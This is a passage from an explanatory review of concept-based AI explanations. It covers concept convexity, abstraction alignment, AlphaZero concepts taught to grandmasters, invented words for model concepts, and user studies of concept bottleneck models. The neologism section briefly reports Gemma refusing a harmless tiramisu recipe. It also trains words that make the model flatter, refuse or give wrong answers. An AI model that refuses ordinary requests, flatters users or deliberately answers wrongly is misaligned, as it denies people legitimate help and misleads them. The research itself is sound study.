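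But the data may lie on a curved surface, where a straight line can pass through regions with no real images. To measure graph convexity, the researchers linked each image to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between the two bird images. If the route passed through four other images and three of them were birds, the score was 0.75.

The team applied both measures to networks that process photographs, speech, text, body movement and images of blood cells. In all five areas, categories were much more convex than random groupings, and further training on those categories usually made them even more convex.

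Some of this convexity comes from how classifiers work. The last step of a typical classifier divides the space with flat boundaries, and Tětková and colleagues prove that the resulting regions are always convex in the Euclidean sense. They would be convex even if the network had learned arbitrary categories. The scores from earlier layers are better evidence, because nothing forces the regions there to be convex.

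The researchers also tested whether convexity helps learning, as the theory of conceptual spaces predicts. Categories that were more convex before the extra training tended to be easier to recognise after it, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. The researchers call this a strong association. Jensen (2025) goes further in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, claiming that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so convexity is a poor guide to how well a model will learn any particular category.

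#### Convex but unlike ours

A network could have perfectly convex categories and still arrange them in a way that makes no sense to people. For example, it might keep apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes in four convex regions but put the lemons next to the cars. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) tested how often convexity and human-like similarity occur together by measuring the graph convexity of 27 broad categories in THINGS and odd-one-out accuracy at every layer of several vision transformers.

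In the first half of the networks, the two measures rose together. In the later layers, they often parted, and in networks with further training on ImageNet labels the correlation became strongly negative. The table shows the last layer of three networks before and after that training:

| Network | Convexity before | Convexity after | Odd-one-out accuracy before | Odd-one-out accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
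| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.8% |

The representations of all three models became more convex, but only ViT's became more like people's. Data2vec's accuracy fell almost to chance. A likely reason is that a classifier only has to separate its categories, and placing lemons near apples doesn't help it do that.

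The reverse intervention had a smaller but more consistent effect. Transforming the last layer of the original networks to match human choices raised accuracy by an average of 13.7 points, and raised convexity by a few points in five of the six networks. So human-like similarity may encourage convex categories, even though convexity doesn't guarantee such similarity.

### Do a model's mistakes follow a human hierarchy?

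Most of these tests examine a model's internal geometry, but *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's predictions, based on the idea that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar. If the model has learned the category "tree", it should sometimes mistake a maple for an oak, but rarely for an elephant.

The method needs a hierarchy of concepts that people have already agreed on. It gives each broader concept the sum of the model's probabilities for the labels under it. If a model gives 60% to "oak", 20% to "maple" and 20% to "willow", then "tree" gets 100%.

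A score called abstraction match measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level. Uncertainty here is entropy, which is about 0.95 for a 60/20/20 split (using natural logarithms):

| Labels with 60%, 20% and 20% | Broader categories | Uncertainty that remains | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, willow | Trees (100%) | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish (60%), aquatic mammals (40%) | 0.67 | 29% |
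| Elephant, mushroom, bottle | Three different categories | 0.95 | 0% |

From the percentages alone, the model looks equally unsure in all three cases. Given the hierarchy, the mistake about trees looks harmless, but confusing an elephant with a mushroom suggests that the model may be relying on something like the colour grey.

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes and 20 broader categories. The network labelled 67.7% of the test images correctly. In nearly half of all cases, it concentrated its probability on a single class or a single broader category, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Some categories worked well, such as "people", which resolved 74% of the uncertainty for pictures of babies, boys, girls, men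 and women.

#### When the human hierarchy is at fault

A poor match can come from the human categories used for comparison rather than from the model. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. This zoological distinction is hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide, and many people would group the three animals together. The dataset also splits vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" only because every broader category must have exactly five members, so a model that ignores this split hasn't made a mistake.

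The same issue arose with medical data. Four experts used the method to examine MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records in which coders had labelled each stay with standard disease codes. They found that the coders' use of the codes sometimes didn't follow the World Health Organization's official hierarchy. Some of the differences pointed to known faults in the hierarchy, a few of which the WHO had recently corrected.

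Three language researchers used the method on models that fill in a person's profession. One model's most likely answer for a musician was "magician", but the model gave almost all of its probability to kinds of artist. In such cases, a system could report "artist" instead of a specific wrong guess. The researchers also found professions that a model confused for no obvious reason, such as lawyer and painter. They suspected these confusions came from words that happened to occur together in the training text.

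Abstraction alignment is more useful for explaining a model than a similarity score because it is based on the model's predictions. But it infers concepts from confusions, and a model can confuse two things for reasons other than a shared concept. For example, a network might confuse oaks with maples because both appear against the sky. Its abstraction match for "tree" would then be high even if it had learned nothing about trees.

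### Does a human-like structure make concepts good for explanation?

Human concepts are arguably better for explaining a model that represents similarity the way people do. People understand a concept by extending it from familiar examples to new ones. If a model represents the same things as similar, a reader who has seen a few examples of "animal" will usually be right about what else the model classifies as one. Muttenthaler and colleagues found some support for this. When a model with extra training to match human similarity judgments disagreed with a model without it, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more often with the model that had the training.

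However, similarity doesn't show which concepts a prediction depends on. Suppose two classifiers share a network that represents each bird by the redness of its crown and the stripes on its chest. One classifier uses only the crown to decide whether a bird is a finch, and the other uses only the chest. Their activations are identical, so they get the same RSA correlation and odd-one-out score, but "red crown" explains only the first classifier's answers.

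The same limitation applies to the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found. They measured how much each dimension matters for choosing the odd one out, but VGG-16's real task is to label images. A dimension can be important for one task and irrelevant to the other.

Similarity scores also don't measure how easy a concept is to find in the network. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer, far fewer concepts matched a single unit, so a method that names single units would find fewer of them. But a rotation leaves every distance and angle between the layer's representations of images unchanged, so RSA would give the layer the same score before and after.

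People often disagree about the THINGS triplets, so there is no single human structure to match. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws that a technical system perhaps shouldn't copy. A model that matches the average person might group whales with sharks, which would suit many readers but not a marine biologist. If an explanation has a known audience, it would be better to collect similarity judgments from that audience.

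Where a model's concepts differ from its readers' concepts, an explanation should show the difference. If a classifier's "animal" concept also responds to cages, renaming it "animal or cage" is less elegant but keeps readers from inferring that every image that activates it contains an animal. Replacing it with a cleaner concept from a more human-like model would hide the response to cages, which readers need to know about. Comparing individual dimensions is more useful here than an overall score because it identifies the images on which a familiar name will mislead people.

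## Can people learn concepts that only the model has?

A model may rely on a concept that none of the explanation's readers know. Someone can try to teach them the concept, or the explanation can leave it out, which keeps the explanation readable but hides part of what the model does. The completeness score gives a rough idea of how much the explanation loses without it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that users label the concepts they care about, calculate the score, and look for more concepts if it is too low. If they run out of familiar concepts before the score is high enough, the remaining gap reflects the limits of using only concepts people already know.

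For some tasks, training a model to use concepts that are easy to put into words seems to reduce its accuracy little, if at all. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained text classifiers that each discover 20 concepts, with a penalty for concepts that are hard to describe. One language model describes each concept from passages that activate it strongly. Another uses the description to highlight matching passages in new texts, and the penalty grows with the difference between these highlights and the classifier's own attention. On seven tasks, such as classifying reviews and news articles, the classifiers were at least as accurate as RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. But people wrote those texts for other people and chose the labels, so the classifiers may have needed few concepts that people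 lack. A chess program that beats every human is a harder case because it may rely on more of them.

### What makes a concept hard for people?

Psychologists have studied this question with simple logical rules. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared rules that sort eight objects into two groups of four. The same kinds of rule can sort birds that differ in whether they have a red crown, a striped chest and a curved beak.

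| Rule for "finch" | Shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The crown is red | red | 1 |
| The bird has both a red crown and a striped chest, or neither | (red and striped) or (not red and not striped) | 4 |
| The bird has an odd number of the three features | (red and ((striped and curved) or (not striped and not curved))) or (not red and ((striped and not curved) or (not striped and curved))) | 10 |

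Each rule picks out four of the eight possible birds, but people found the first kind easiest to learn and the last kind hardest. Looking at one or two features doesn't help at all with the last rule, and many learners would have to memorise all eight birds.

The psychologist Jacob Feldman tested 41 types of rule and reported in 2000 that a rule's difficulty rises in proportion to the length of its shortest formula. This relationship is approximate. The rule "If the crown is red, check for stripes; otherwise check for a curved beak" also needs only four mentions, but people in the 1961 experiments found this kind of rule harder than the second one in the table.

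A rule's length also depends on the starting vocabulary, as with "green" and "grue". The third rule is short for someone who treats "an odd number of" as a basic term. A model's concept may likewise be simple in the model's terms but very long in ours. Teaching people the missing term could then make the rule short for them too.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the network still developed many concepts that correspond to human ones (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept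 discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

#### Finding the concepts

The team began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably involved ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

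v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activations in a worse one. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 2) at the first step, and (4, 2) and (2, 2) at the second. The vector (1, 0) works, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The method chooses the vector with the smallest total of absolute values, which makes most of its entries zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some margin.) If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

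Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- Teachability: the "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that show the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. The team compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
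- Novelty: the team tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions for human games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter shows that an idea is unusual in the games people play, but some people may still know it.

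#### The lessons and the results

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles covering three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

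| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever", and his score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

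This concept is hard to define, though. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and admit that the link between the examples may not be obvious. A player could learn to find such moves without being able to explain them, which would be more useful for playing chess than for explaining AlphaZero.

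#### What the study leaves open

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, and any set of changes that fits both these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7, so the evidence for an improvement is much weaker than the reported error implies.

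A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The AI student could be compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games before the second test. The players may have improved only because they learned to expect surprising answers or got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with top players, who look for surprising moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Giving half of the players solutions for the wrong concepts would separate these explanations from actual learning of the concepts.

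Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second test but then chose another, so some may have learned more than their scores show.

### Do people see the general idea in a set of examples?

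The grandmasters had plenty of practice at learning from examples. Other people may find it harder to see what a varied set of examples has in common. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each judgment with snippets from other images that supposedly showed the same concept.

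For a photograph of children playing football beside the tracks, a precise set of snippets would show more children playing football beside tracks. A generalised set would show various games beside tracks. Other sets showed the same wrong activity every time, or the right activity in the wrong place. Müller expected people to rate the generalised sets as highly as the precise ones, because the danger comes from being near the tracks, not from football. But people rated the generalised sets lower, about the same as the sets with the wrong activity. They did notice when the snippets showed the wrong position relative to the tracks.

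Varied examples are the best way to show that football doesn't matter, but readers may take the variety for a mistake. Participants in the study rated the AI without having a lesson first, and some may have understood the general idea but still preferred an exact match. Telling readers what the examples have in common might help, if there is a word for it.

### New words for a model's concepts

There is often no existing word for a concept that only the model has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might work, but point out that people would struggle to discuss houses if they had to describe one every time. A new word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat", and it avoids a false sense of familiarity. If researchers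 call a unit a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment, while an invented name reminds them that they don't yet know what the unit tracks.

To teach a language model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to the model's vocabulary with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. They put the word in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then minimises

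average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

where x is the prompt, y₊ is the response with the concept, y₋ is the one without it, and the loss L is lower when the model favours y₊. Only the new word's embedding changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Most of the first experiments taught human concepts to a model. One taught Google's Gemma model a new word for "diverse". Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. The new word raised this chance considerably.

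In one experiment, Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma gave ones that scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for a "not good" response, which fits the low scores it often gave its own refusals. Researchers can learn something about a model this way, but nobody tested whether other people could learn the word.

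#### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts and asked Gemma to define them. To check a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

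| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked well, but a stronger model, Gemini, wrote them from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Gemini could have used Gemma's writing style as well as its definitions.

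The synonyms are less convincing. Gemma produced "small" and "tiny" for "wrong answers", and "solitary" and "lone" for frequent use of "like". The researchers had started both embeddings from the word "single", so these synonyms probably reflect the starting point more than the concept.

Oddly, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that describes single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4. So "lack" means something like "brief" to both models but not to people. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

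This shows that a definition can pass the test by working on a model even if it would mislead a person. Sun and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since it uses language models to judge what people will understand.

Later work has mostly tried to make the words more useful for controlling models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words worked better than a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. It also found that a model asked to explain a new word sometimes invents more words, which doesn't help a reader. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes words that carry whole skills. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds training questions about the word itself, such as asking the model to describe it or recognise examples. This may produce better definitions,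 but they would be weaker evidence of what the model had learned on its own, because it would have been trained to answer such questions.

### Can people understand every machine concept?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a model's concept "alien" if it affects the model's behaviour but people could never understand it. The strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important about how a model behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures without arguing for either, but they think research into the inner workings of models depends on the weak one.

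One reason for optimism is that minds may be able to share explanations much as general-purpose computers can run each other's programs, given enough time and memory. A model's concepts should also be fairly compact, because a network that does well on new inputs must have found regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. The grandmasters' progress is also somewhat encouraging.

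The computer analogy is the weakest part of this case. A person with a pencil could carry out every multiplication in a network and understand nothing about it, because understanding requires a description short enough to think with. Feldman's result suggests that descriptions quickly become too long for this, since people already struggled when a description mentioned three features a total of ten times. A description that is short in the model's vocabulary may also depend on hundreds of other unfamiliar concepts, which a reader would have to learn first.

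The chess study can't settle this question, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable. We can't tell from the study how many of the 97.6% that failed the first filter were beyond human understanding, since many may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues also chose students who were among the best players in the world, because a learner has to be close to understanding a concept already. A concept that a grandmaster can learn in a few puzzles may therefore be too hard for a club player.

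Even if the weak version is true, it may not be enough. In the coin-flip example, a reader who knows all the concepts but one can still only guess. An auditor worried about a rare failure needs to understand more than most of the model's behaviour, because the failure may be in the rest. A better test than the chess study would select concepts by how much the model's predictions depend on them, whether or not they look teachable, then record how many of them people learn and how long it takes.

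## Do concept-based explanations help the people who use them?

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas to improve their own play, but most people who read an explanation have a decision to make, such as whether to remove a mole or trust an email. These readers may like the explanation, get better at predicting the model's answers, or make better decisions with its help, but one of these doesn't guarantee another. For example, a birdwatcher could find a list of concepts clear, correctly predict that the classifier will label a finch a wren, and then record the wrong bird by following the classifier.

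Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that user studies usually test whether people find the explanations informative or can predict what the model will do, and that very few measure decisions. Informativeness and prediction are easier to measure than the benefits Poeta and colleagues expect from concept-based explanations, which are deeper insight for users and help in detecting a model's biases.

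### Liking the explanation and predicting the model

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it is useful. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played Blackjack with an AI adviser and then rated its explanations. The highest average rating was 0.78 out of 1, from players who saw concepts alongside an accurate model's suggestions. But players who got the same suggestions with no explanation still gave the explanations an average rating of 0.74, as high as some of the groups that saw concepts.

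Evidence is mixed on whether concepts help people predict what a model will do. Bogani and colleagues cite studies in which concepts helped, while Furby and colleagues cite studies in which concepts did worse than other explanations. One paper appears in both sets of studies. In the 2023 study on the number of concepts, even the shortest list of concepts had no clear advantage over example images.

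### A test with emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues measured decisions directly in two online experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of two similar birds as Le Conte's sparrow or the Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items.

Both models were concept bottleneck models with six concepts:

| Label | Concepts that point to it |
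|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | Problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction |
| Legitimate email | Update notification, operational tone, reply request |
| Le Conte's sparrow | Warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Savannah sparrow | Crested head, white throat, striped chest |

The researchers divided people into four groups. One had no help, and another saw only the model's label. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten, which means anyone who accepted every label would score 80%.

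| Help from the model | Accuracy with emails | Accuracy with sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help worked better than no help. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, was 0.043 for labels and 0.002 or less for concepts. But the three kinds of help didn't differ significantly from one another.

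With sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the people without help (p = 0.016 and 0.005), while the label group didn't (p = 0.51). But neither concept group differed significantly from the label group (p = 1 and 0.64, after a correction for multiple tests). Concepts could still help more than labels, since the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with changeable concepts as with labels alone, with a plausible range of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 based on the paper's standard error.

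In the sparrow experiment, the researchers also excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed the checks were in the group without help. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, so the experiment may understate the benefit of help.

### Who corrected the concepts, and how well?

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 sparrow participants who changed nothing, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%. This was only just significantly better than the 79% for labels alone (p = 0.049). Their conclusion that interactive concepts can work better than a plain AI label depends on this comparison.

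But people who click are probably more careful in general. The label group had careless members too, but it had no buttons, so the researchers couldn't identify and exclude them. The researchers accept that this self-selection may explain part of the gain, but say it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same exclusion didn't bring a comparable improvement with emails.

Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. In both experiments, the exclusion raised the interactive group's odds of a correct answer relative to no help, from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails (about 24%) and from 1.98 to 2.69 with sparrows (about 36%). The difference between these increases is modest. A better test would require everyone in one group to check the concepts, then compare the whole group with everyone who saw only labels.

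People were fairly good at choosing which concepts to change. With emails, they changed 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. With sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. Even so, they left most of the errors unchanged. People who clicked at least once changed about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

Those percentages can also be misleading, because there are usually more right values than wrong ones. Suppose the model gets one of the six concepts wrong for every item, which makes 10 wrong values and 50 right ones over the whole task. With emails, the average person would then fix 2.2 wrong values and spoil 4.5 right ones. With sparrows, they would fix 3.3 and spoil 2.5. This fits what happened to the labels. People were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others,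 while for emails the figures were 82% and 83%. (People chose where to intervene, so this comparison has a selection problem as well.)

These results differ greatly from those of the original intervention experiments, in which a program always filled in the true value. People also change concepts for other reasons. In the Blackjack study, Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 changes as exploration, for instance because the player moved a slider to a middle value or changed the same concept repeatedly. Changes in that study often made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's suggested moves.

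Corrections seem more promising when the user knows something that the model can't observe. Furby and colleagues describe a system that recommends documents using a list of concepts that represent the user's interests. Letting users edit the list improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%, presumably because people know their own interests best.

### Did clearer concepts make the difference?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective as possible and easy to understand. Most people can see whether a bird's chest has stripes, but whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% for emails.

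The advice is sensible, but the experiments can't establish it because the researchers deliberately paired vague concepts with a familiar task and clear concepts with an unfamiliar one. People gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers about emails but only 12% of those about sparrows. They may have made better use of the sparrow concepts because they had little other knowledge to rely on. To tell whether clarity or unfamiliarity explains the result, someone would have to test clear concepts in a familiar task and vague ones in an unfamiliar task.

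The tasks also differed in how much correcting the concepts could improve the model's accuracy. On the sparrow test images, the model was right 81% of the time with its own concept values and 100% with the dataset's labels. On the test emails, the figures were 92% and 93%. Perfect corrections would therefore have added 19 points for sparrows but only about 1 for emails. This difference alone could explain why changing concepts seemed to help only with sparrows. The email concepts may also have been too incomplete as well as too vague, and Skirzyński and colleagues found that no correction can make up for a missing concept. However, the experiments didn't use a random sample of the test data, so the possible gain may have been different for participants.

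Renaming a concept can make it easier for people to judge but a less accurate description of what the model detects. This happened even with some of the clear sparrow concepts, which the researchers renamed to make them easier to interpret. The model had learned "brown crown" from the dataset's labels, but participants saw "crested head", with a definition describing a small tuft of feathers. Someone who switched off "crested head" because they saw no tuft was telling the classifier that the crown wasn't brown. Similarly, the researchers renamed a concept about the colour of the nape as one about the eyebrow.

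### Two earlier experiments with games

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether concept-based explanations help people learn a game. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert program play, and then played three more games without help. In Connect 4, where players try to line up four counters, the program might explain that it played a column because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Players who saw such explanations improved more than those who saw only the moves, or the moves with numerical values.

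In the second game, players had to land a spacecraft. Every moment of a landing involves several concepts, such as speed, tilt and position, and the full explanations didn't help players. Explanations helped only after the researchers removed the concepts that weren't urgent and merged repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. This is some of the best evidence that a shorter explanation can help people act, because the researchers measured how well players performed instead of asking what they preferred.

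However, the study had only 15 people in each group. The score was the average reward per move under the rules used to train the program, and in Connect 4 those rules gave points for the same concepts the explanations mentioned. Players who had just heard about three-in-a-rows may therefore have scored better without winning more games. The study also measured teaching, so it doesn't show whether concepts help someone decide whether to accept a model's answer.

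The Blackjack experiment, with 104 players in eight groups, is closer to that situation. Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggested move, but this result was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and the researchers ran several tests. Players who changed concepts did not do significantly better than the others.

### Do concepts help experts?

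Experts already know the relevant concepts, so they should be better at checking them. Furby and colleagues also ran a study with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Working with a model that was right on 70% of the images, they were right on 78%. Seven of them changed at least one concept, but this made almost no difference to their accuracy. The study was very small, and everyone saw concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

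Two larger studies tested a similar system on melanomas and harmless moles. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), the model looked for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Clinicians made diagnoses alone, then with the model's label, and finally with the label and the characteristics marked on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the last two stages with an improved model. The table shows the average of the clinicians' accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles:

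| Study | Alone | With labels | With labels and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 2025, 76 dermatologists | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Most of the gain in the 2024 study came from the label, and the extra gain from concepts wasn't significant (p = 0.34). In the 2025 study, concepts added a significant 2.8 points (p = 0.013), but on 16 images that is less than half an image per dermatologist. The stage with concepts also always came second and used the same images. The researchers argue that doctors remember few medical images, but the dermatologists may still have improved by getting used to the task and the system. A control group that saw the labels twice would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

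The improved system showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the earlier one showed every characteristic it had detected. The researchers suggest that the longer list was confusing and that the most confident explanation was more likely to be right. Both suggestions are plausible, and the result from the spacecraft game fits the suggestion that longer lists are confusing. But the 2025 study also used a more accurate model and gave the dermatologists fewer other tasks, so we can't tell which change mattered.

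Experts can share an established vocabulary and still disagree on how to apply it. In the 2024 study, the clinicians also chose the characteristics that explained their own diagnoses. The researchers scored the overlap between lists from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Two people who each choose two characteristics and share one score 0.5. The average score was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model. So a model isn't necessarily wrong when an expert disagrees with its concepts, since two experts might disagree just as much.

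It isn't clear whether experience makes explanations more useful. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining moles through a skin microscope gained slightly more from the concepts. The 2025 study found no such link, but it measured experience in years. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from AI explanations and experts did not gain significantly.

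### Trust and over-reliance

Greater trust in a model is an improvement only if people also get better at telling when it is right. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, concepts raised clinicians' trust in the model by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Clinicians' agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance. The concepts may have made the model more persuasive without helping clinicians judge when it was right.

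Bogani and colleagues found mixed results. When the model mislabelled an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047), so the concepts seem to have helped them notice something wrong. With sparrows, the overall figures imply that people were right on roughly 70% of the model's mistakes without help, 55% with labels and 50% with concepts they couldn't change. The paper reports 60% for concepts they could change. None of these differences for sparrows was significant, but they suggest that concepts can also encourage over-reliance when people don't know the subject well.

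Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups with AI help, but fewer of the people who changed concepts agreed that the system could do the task better than a human novice. In these experiments, the model did do better, getting 80% of the items right compared with 73% to 76% for people without help. Seeing the model's mistakes in detail may have made the people who changed concepts slightly too sceptical.

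Agreement with a model is a doubtful measure of trust. In Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study, overall agreement was 87% when players changed concepts and 77% when they didn't. But the researchers counted it as agreement if a player matched any label the model gave, before or after a change, so players who made more changes had more chances to agree. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was 77% in both cases. In their dermatology study, doctors agreed with the first label less often on images where they changed a concept. The researchers take this as a sign that the doctors judged better when to trust the model, but the doctors may have changed concepts because they already doubted the label.

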